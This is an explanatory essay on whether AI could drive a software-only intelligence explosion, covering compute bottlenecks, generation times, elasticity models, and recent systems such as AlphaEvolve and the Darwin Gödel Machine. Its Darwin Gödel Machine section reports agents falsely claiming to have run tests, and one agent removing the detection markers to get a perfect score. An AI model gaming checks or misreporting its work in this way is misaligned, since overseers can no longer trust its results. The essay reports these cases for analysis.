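An accelerating loop may still start slowly or soon run out of things to improve. Forethought's model therefore has two other important parameters: how much the research speeds up when AI takes it over, and how far current software is from the best possible.

The model replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. This produces 900 times as much thinking, but far less than 900 times as much progress. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress and hardware doesn't speed up, software progress would have to become about 10 times faster to produce that average. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speedup separately, their answers implied a factor of 28.

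The model's own formula gives a factor of about 15, which is 2.8 for the 30 copies multiplied by 5.5 for the 30-fold speed. The copies add less than the speed because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Forethought allows for less capable AI having already found some of the easy gains, and uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

Under the same formula, any later acceleration is gradual. The formula sets λ to 0.6 and gives thinking and experiments equal weight as inputs to research, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises the rate of progress by only 23%. At r = 2, each software doubling then takes 90% as long as the one before, rather than 71%. At the median r of 1.2, it takes 97% as long.

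The least certain number in the model is how far software can improve before it reaches its limit. Forethought starts from the estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as that training. Allowing for uncertainty, the range is from a hundred to a million times.

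Human learning should also leave room for improvement. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, at one per second. By the Chinchilla rule for training language models, that is far too little data for its size, and a smaller network trained on far more data could match it with perhaps a ten-thousandth to a hundred-thousandth of the computation. This assumes that a rule for transformers also holds for brains. People also spend little of their lives studying machine learning, and their teaching materials could be better. Multiplying such factors gives a further efficiency gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴ times, but Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10¹⁰ because they suspected they had counted some gains twice.

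Software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limit. Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so this corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. A loop that starts with r above 1 therefore slows down well before the limit and never reaches the infinity in Jones's equation.

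Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| at least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Those years include progress from both hardware and software, so to match them in one year, software alone has to make six years of its usual progress.

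But this doesn't require any acceleration. If software progress starts out 8 times faster than before, the median assumption, and stays at that speed, it covers eight years of progress in one. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial jump. The chance of ten years of progress in one is about 20%, and this is a better test of the loop because in most runs the pace would have to keep rising to get there. Toby Ord has since questioned whether such gains amount to growing intelligence at all.

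### Waiting for the next training run

Unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, a present-day AI system can't improve itself just by installing a better method, because its abilities lie in its trained weights. A new design or training method usually helps only after developers have trained a new model with it. For the largest models, that training takes months, which sets a minimum time between generations.

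Eth and Davidson suggest two ways round this delay. One is to concentrate on improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better instructions, better tools and short periods of extra training. The other is to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

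In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson calculated how much acceleration would slow if some software progress went into making training faster. Suppose software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. Training must also become twice as fast to keep up, which takes one more doubling. The pace of research then doubles after every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows very fast loops most, because two doublings are needed where one would have been enough.

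The delay is much longer if training runs are still long when AI takes over AI research. In a second calculation, the first run lasts 100 days and the pace of research is about ten times today's. Retraining then lengthens the time software takes to reach infinity from about 5 months to about 16. It also roughly triples the time under other settings, and about doubles it when the first run lasts 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

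Both calculations assume that developers can always shorten a training run, by dividing it among more chips or in some other way. If some of the steps have to follow one another, a run has a minimum length, and the loop can't reach infinity however large r is. Its cycles would settle to a steady length, like those of the hardware loop with three months in the factory. Progress could still be very fast, with each run producing a much better model. The software limit in Davidson and Houlden's model rules out infinity anyway, and adding retraining to the model hardly changed their probabilities.

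A better model may also need better training data. Developers now get much of their data from people, for instance by paying experts for worked examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this source will stop being useful once AI is more capable than the experts, and that AI systems would then have to produce better data than any that exists. The paper predicts that this will slow the loop but not stop it, because training by trial and error already produces some better data than humans do. Such training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but much of AI research is harder to check.

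### Researchers without enough experiments

The derivation so far includes only thinking as an input to research. But researchers test a training method by training a model with it, which takes compute. In a software-only loop, that compute stays fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies. How much the fixed compute matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

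Economists define the elasticity of substitution, σ, through prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough careful thought can make up for missing experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute eventually helps very little, just as a thousand cooks sharing one oven won't bake much more bread than ten.

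Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this to argue in 2025 that a software-only loop would not last long. They had no estimate for AI research, so they looked to other industries. Oberfield and Raval had estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett thought a value like this was enough to end the loop before software became ten times as efficient.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson's reply, reconstructs their argument with a standard formula:

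speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute and L is the amount of thinking. Both start at 1, so the speed also starts at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and the speed approaches a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ).

| σ | ρ | Maximum speed of progress, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
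| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0 | no maximum |

With the manufacturing figure, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold. Progress would then slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while the effective amount of research could no longer grow.

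The maximum speed also depends on the weights in the formula, which are both one half in the table. With a ρ of −0.4, the maximum is only about 3 times the starting speed if compute has a weight of two thirds, and about 16 times if it has a weight of one third.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in a factory. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but a software-only loop would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise their work around whichever input has become plentiful. Millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise theirs in only days or weeks.

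These points make the manufacturing figure less relevant but don't provide a better one. Davidson based his estimate of ρ on how much unlimited researchers of the highest ability could speed up software progress. He found a maximum of tenfold or less implausible, and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, because such researchers could catch errors before running experiments, stop failing experiments early, and learn more from small ones. This led him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute makes little difference until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. The estimate relies on his intuitions and those of the AI researchers he talked to, and he acknowledged that a sceptic can simply accept a low maximum.

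He also argues that the supposedly fixed input can grow, because if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This is a good reply if those are the experiments researchers need. But they may need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and better software doesn't let them run more of those. When it doubles the effective compute of an experiment, it also doubles that of the frontier model the experiment has to resemble.

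Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. The finding that most of the measured gain came from scaling up two ideas weakens this answer, because measured progress could then have stayed steady even if discovery slowed.

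Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Two estimates from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which came out a few months after this exchange, was the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, estimating each company's staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and research compute by year. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, so they could examine how far the companies had responded by shifting from people to compute.

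The first model has two inputs, researchers and compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when the price of a researcher rose by 10% relative to compute, these companies used about 28% more compute per employee. If this estimate describes AI research, research labor can easily replace compute, and whether the loop accelerates depends on r, as in the simple derivation.

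The second model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though calculations became cheaper. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

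Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, the loop can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is unlikely, and if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. So their two models, fitted to the same 27 observations, lead to opposite conclusions about whether the loop can explode.

We can't tell from the data which of the two models is right. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company in every year. This matters most for the second model, as they point out, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression and cancels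 out. The regression is left measuring how the number of staff varied with relative wages among company-years with the same training compute, which reveals very little about experiments.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the first estimate of σ. The estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, with a different way of calculating the price of compute. By Davidson's formula with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow progress to speed up about 300-fold, so being below 1 would matter little at first, but a σ near zero would stop the loop almost at once.

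Whitfill returned to the problem with Anson Ho in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers, and their central estimates of r were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. For language models, they also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute after the launch of ChatGPT. Each year, staff had grown by a factor of about 2.3 and compute by about 3.7, while the efficiency of language models had grown by about 3. Weighting compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives an r of just under 1.

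That figure still assumes that compute grows with the number of researchers. If compute stays fixed and σ is 1, only the third of research effort that comes from thinking can grow, so r falls to about 0.3. The same correction puts all the central estimates below 1.

Davidson and Houlden had made a much smaller correction at this step, from 4 to 3. Dividing the 4 by three instead, with the rest of their calculation unchanged, lowers their median r from 1.2 to about 0.5. Their reason for the smaller cut was that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, and researchers hadn't been getting more of those anyway. But Whitfill and Wu's second model makes the same assumption. If near-frontier experiments matter that much and thinking can't replace them, additional AI researchers add very little, and the loop fails for a different reason.

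The weight of two thirds is also questionable, because it is inferred from what companies spend, assuming that markets are competitive. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, thought that having a tenth of the compute would make their own progress about 40% slower, which implies a weight of only about 0.2. But their estimate is a guess about working with less compute, while the loop would require many more researchers to share the same amount.

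Ho and Whitfill also doubt the data and the equation. OpenAI's staff count leaves out university research, which contributed ideas too and has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. Jones wrote his equation for economies whose research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but models of the loop apply it to increases of many factors of ten. Taken literally, the equation also implies that an enormous number of researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, before any experiment had finished.

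They propose testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their discoveries. Researchers could also train models of many sizes to see which improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. Confirming the answer at the frontier would require a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

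## 2026: does growing efficiency mean growing intelligence?

Most models of the software-only loop describe growth in the efficiency of AI software. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each researcher is no better than before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that an important gap remains in modelling an explosion of intelligence itself.

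He considers a labour explosion something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably combine the two. Forethought had tried to allow for this by doubling r, on the grounds that more efficient training also makes smarter models possible. But doubling r treats a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of extra ordinary ones, which is wrong if the smarter researcher has an idea that no number of its predecessors would have had.

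The lower bound also assumes that extra copies are useful. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam argues that groups of AI agents finish many tasks sooner than one agent, but that adding agents helps much less with harder problems and may eventually stop helping. He concedes that there is little experimental data so far. The introduction to his article mentions a possible counterexample. OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow, and many people credit the claimed solution to a large group of agents. If Naam is right, a labour explosion would speed up research without adding many new abilities.

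### Bigger steps and shorter rounds

Ord's main result is about the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. Jones's equation has no generation time. It treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute.

Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up the sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps this short make little difference to a listener, but an AI system's steps can last months or years.

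Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If growth is continuous, ability reaches infinity after exactly one year, but if the gains arrive in yearly steps, it has only reached 2 by then. The table compares this stepwise loop with one that adds only 1 per round but takes half as long for each round as for the previous one.

| Rounds completed | Growing gains: ability | Growing gains: years passed | Fixed gains: ability | Fixed gains: years passed |
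|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 42 | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 4 | 5 | 1.88 |
| 5 | about 3.3 million | 5 | 6 | 1.94 |

The ability of the loop with growing gains always stays finite, because the loop completes only a finite number of rounds by any date and each round adds a finite amount. The loop with fixed gains completes infinitely many rounds in two years, so its ability reaches infinity.

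Ord's theorem generalises this. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability grows without bound. With Chalmers's shrinking gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, for example, capability levels off about 21% above its starting point, however short the generations become.

Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies ability A by 2ᴬ. Starting from 1, ability is a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years. It never reaches infinity, because the total length of the rounds grows without limit. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to ability, yet ability reaches infinity after about 100.6 years.

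But its ability is only about 70 after fifty years and about 500 after a hundred. In practice, the loop that never reaches infinity is far more explosive. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to danger, and Ord doesn't use it as one. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

The theorem is more useful for interpreting trends. In the table's first loop, ability doubles once in the first year and nearly 11 times in the fifth, so its doubling time falls from a year to about five weeks while the generation time stays the same. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity by some date. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, the measure grows about 310-fold in a year but never reaches infinity.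 Jones's equation can't represent this kind of growth, because all faster-than-exponential growth in it reaches infinity by a finite date.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new technology for printing chips takes decades, and a better pre-training method takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects repeated redesigns to stop yielding improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He suggests governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

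This result reverses part of the argument that better algorithms matter more than faster machines. Solomonoff's hardware loop can reach infinity through speed alone, even if the quality of thought doesn't improve. A new algorithm brings infinity closer only if it shortens the rounds, for instance by making training faster. An algorithm that makes the next system far more intelligent without shortening its training doesn't help meet the condition on generation times, even though it may be much more important.

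### When infinity is unremarkable

Ord also warns that a trend's shape depends on the scale, as with chess ratings, which are logarithmic. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential on one reasonable scale but not on another. If one scale is the logarithm of the other, though, growth that reaches infinity on one also reaches it on the other, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

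This agreement fails if one scale has a maximum. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes at random, on average once every 10 hours. It gets through an hour's work without a mistake about 90% of the time. At one mistake every 100 hours, this rises to 99%, and at one every 1,000 hours, to 99.9%. If the average time between mistakes went to infinity next March, the success rate would reach 100%, so the infinity would simply mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at that work.

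Ord thinks METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. An infinite horizon would mean only that the system could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests perfectly, at any length. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at continuing to learn after training.

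The same problem affects effective compute, the measure closest to the one used in models of the software-only loop. With current designs and training methods, even unlimited effective compute might not produce good work in fields where no program can check the answers. So a software-only loop could increase efficiency without limit and still not produce the new abilities that people expect from an intelligence explosion.

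### Ceilings and phases

Any real explosion would stop somewhere, and Ord lists several possible ceilings.

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict everything.
- Intelligence may depend on resources, and the Sun is only one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computing.
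- The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design using the same compute.
- Training data contains little about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- Weaknesses in the AI system that starts the process may stop it before it reaches any of these limits.

An explosion could therefore end well short of perfect intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels. The limits of neural networks and training data matter most for new abilities. A loop that only perfects neural networks might never lead to a different design that would go further.

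Ord thinks a minimum generation time would probably limit growth before the ceiling on ability does. He describes a plausible explosion in phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as ability approaches its ceiling.

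For example, if each round improves ability by 50% and the rounds shorten from a year to a month, annual growth rises from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold. Growth is faster than exponential only while the rounds are getting shorter.

No measurement of r over a limited period can show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on the loop's whole future course. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but r could later fall, or the generation time could stop shrinking.

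### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stopped growing. This question is easier to test. They call such a speedup a self-sustaining acceleration, and use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time.

They describe the loop as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the version they calibrate, the chain has three links:

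1. how much algorithmic progress extra research effort brings, which is the same as r;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

The loop's strength is the product of the three, and progress accelerates by itself if that product is above 1. The earlier models of full automation assumed that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues leave the size of that effect open, so their condition also applies while people still do much of the work.

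They set r to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so for the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort. They put this at about 15% more research productivity per point, although with compounding it is nearer 17%.

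To estimate the actual effect, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the time of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed.

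Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so research output should rise by less than engineers' productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% a point. The loop would then have to be 3.6 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam reaches a similar estimate, 5 to 10 times, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

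However, other uncertainties could put the loop above the threshold. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues say each point's effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points raised productivity by 19%. The value of r is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10 times a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, while research effort only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than assumed, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

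The third link, estimated by comparing models' scores with their training compute, also has a problem. The estimate assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which isn't true when the gains depend on scale. The calibration gives no sign that the loop already sustains itself, but its inputs are too rough to show how far away that is. More direct evidence exists but is hard to check. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind METR's later estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's progress.

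A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself could still be strengthened by an economic one. Better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI better again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could be self-sustaining even if algorithms didn't improve. They expect it to be slower than the software loop. Unlike a software-only loop, it needs a growing supply of chips and power stations.

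### Progress in only part of the system

An acceleration can also end because AI improves only some of the algorithms it depends on. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make that stage 10 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If they make it 100 times as efficient, the total is still 50.5. Improving that stage can never cut the total by more than half, because the other stage still uses 50 units.

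Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at the part that AI doesn't improve. A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no AI can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where changes are cheap to test, such as in making a model run faster, and less with new network designs. In a METR experiment that fits this expectation, AI agents trying to speed up the small NanoGPT model found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

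Even a loop that keeps accelerating might improve AI only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on feedback from the narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, they must keep benefiting enough from each gain in efficiency.

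For example, suppose efficiency doubles after 12 months, again after 6 more, then after 3, and so on, approaching infinity at 24 months. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 10 points of broad capability, the next 5, and the next 2.5, halving each time. Broad capability then grows at a steady 10 points a year and has gained only 20 points by month 24, so people outside AI research would see no acceleration.

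How likely this is depends on how much one ability helps with others. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks whether AI that is superhuman in a few areas would easily learn the rest, or whether developers would have to work on each area separately. He compares this to a country that teaches its people mainly mathematics. The best students might do well in many demanding jobs, but the country wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice. He bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, not a few general tricks, and points out that AI has so far improved coding and mathematics much more than most other work.

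Another possible cause of that pattern is that AI systems get far more practice in fields where programs can check the answers. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that AI research is checkable in the same way, so AI should soon become very good at it too. If he is right, the narrow loop could become strong. That wouldn't settle Hanson's question, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest one way narrow progress could spread. A system that only tries to improve test scores might discover how to learn new tasks from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

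### Do improvements reproduce?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one that shows whether an epidemic will spread:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later rounds, and if it is below 1, their effects die away. With a = 3 and σ = 2, a laboratory that retains half of the effect has an R of 0.75, while one that retains 80% has an R of 1.2. Managers could therefore raise R above 1 by getting AI-generated ideas into new models more reliably, without making AI any more intelligent.

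In this model, more staff or compute can speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress isn't evidence that the loop sustains itself. The delay between rounds limits how fast improvements multiply. If R is 2 and each round takes six months, a small lead can at most double every six months, regardless of budget.

Burtsev also shows that laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.8 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from the other's, their combined R is 1.1. An explosion might then come from several laboratories learning from one another, without any single self-improving AI.

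The model doesn't predict whether any of this will happen, because nobody has measured its main quantities. In its illustrative scenarios, raising the parameter *a* from 0.5 to 15 shortens the time between human-level AI and superintelligence from 53 years to less than six months. The periods of self-amplification also end as research gets harder, unless someone finds a new approach.

It measures capability by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard falls. A task that no earlier system could do at any price has no starting cost to compare with. So R can show whether savings lead to further savings, but not whether the loop produces new abilities.

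According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Harder research makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since r can still be above 1.

The rise in resources needed for progress also depends on the unit used to measure it. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points to Epoch's index, ten more points always take about 4.7 times as much effective compute. Each point would then take more effective compute than the last, even if every doubling of efficiency took the same amount of research. Estimates from past research also measure how hard ideas were to find for the researchers who looked for them. A more intelligent researcher might easily find some ideas that were almost impossible for anyone to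 find before, and we can't tell from past spending how many such ideas there are.

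## 2025 to December 2026: AI systems at work on their own algorithms

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, by 1%. The gain was small, but it was an actual example of the feedback loop that earlier writers had described in theory. AI companies have since published many figures on how much their systems help to build the next ones. Some are far larger, but they don't all measure the same thing. A figure may describe code that runs faster, a better algorithm, or a discovery that people had looked for and missed. The human share of the work also varies, from choosing the problem to doing most of the research.

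### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve looks for better programs by a kind of selective breeding.

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better versions so far and shows them to a language model along with their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes. A fast version of Gemini makes most of the suggestions, and a slower, more capable one makes fewer but better ones.
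4. The evaluator runs each new version. AlphaEvolve stores the promising ones and goes back to step 2.

Lenat found around 1980 that mutation guided by good heuristics far outperformed random mutation. AlphaEvolve guides its mutations with a model trained on an enormous amount of human code, so nobody has to write the heuristics.

AlphaEvolve improved the rule that divides Gemini's large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. The new rule made these multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve did in days what would have taken engineers months. The gain was modest, and it was algorithmic because the chips stayed the same.

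The two percentages imply that the multiplications took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. If every round of the loop cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 35 years at six months a round. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said that a round takes months.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications of single numbers. It works for complex numbers. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice reduces the 4×4 total to 49. An earlier DeepMind system got down to 47 in 2022, but only in an arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

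Saving one multiplication in 49 is a reduction of only 2%, but the saving compounds for large matrices, because each can be divided into a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices, which can be divided the same way. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, and its lead keeps growing with size, as mergesort's did. In practice the method doesn't speed up AI chips, because their circuits suit the schoolbook method and the new one needs many extra additions. The 48-multiplication method therefore played no part in the 1% cut in training time.

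The matrix multiplication method is still the better candidate for a new ability, since mathematicians had wanted one like it for 56 years. They soon reworked it into a version that needs no complex numbers. But when DeepMind's researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and beat it in only about a fifth. In every case, people had chosen the problem and written the evaluator. AlphaEvolve also can't work on the many research questions whose answers can't be scored quickly and automatically.

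### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same month. It uses a test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's original design required before each rewrite.

The system rewrites a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the scaffold of tools and instructions around it. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. The first agent can do little more than run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and gives it a record of tasks it failed. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system picks high-scoring agents more often, but every agent keeps some chance of being picked, because even a mediocre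 agent may lead to a good one.

| Test | First agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (problems from real software projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents gave themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, a memory of earlier attempts, and a procedure for trying several solutions and choosing the best. Human engineers had already built such features into their own agents. The gain was mostly algorithmic, since the same model performed better with a better scaffold, although trying several solutions also uses more compute per task.

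To test whether self-improvement mattered, the researchers had the first agent make all the changes, so the improver never got better. The best score on SWE-bench was then about 39%, which means roughly two thirds of the gain didn't depend on self-improvement. In another test, they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, and the score reached only about 23%. Keeping many earlier versions to build on therefore mattered more than having a better improver. Eighty rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have continued, and Ord expects improvements from redesigning a scaffold to run out quickly when the underlying model stays the same.

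Replacing proofs with tests brought back EURISKO's old problem. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false claims. Scores can mislead even when agents don't cheat. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

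### Claude inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes AI working on a much larger share of the process. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says, "We are not there yet."

In one test, Claude has to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

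This is an algorithmic gain, but its size depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. If the faster code does the same calculations on the same chip, the original can't have used more than about 2% of the chip's capacity. Training code at a leading company uses far more than that, so it couldn't be sped up 52-fold in this way. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain came from code that engineers had already tuned. The test is better evidence of how fast Claude's skill has grown than of how much faster training has become.

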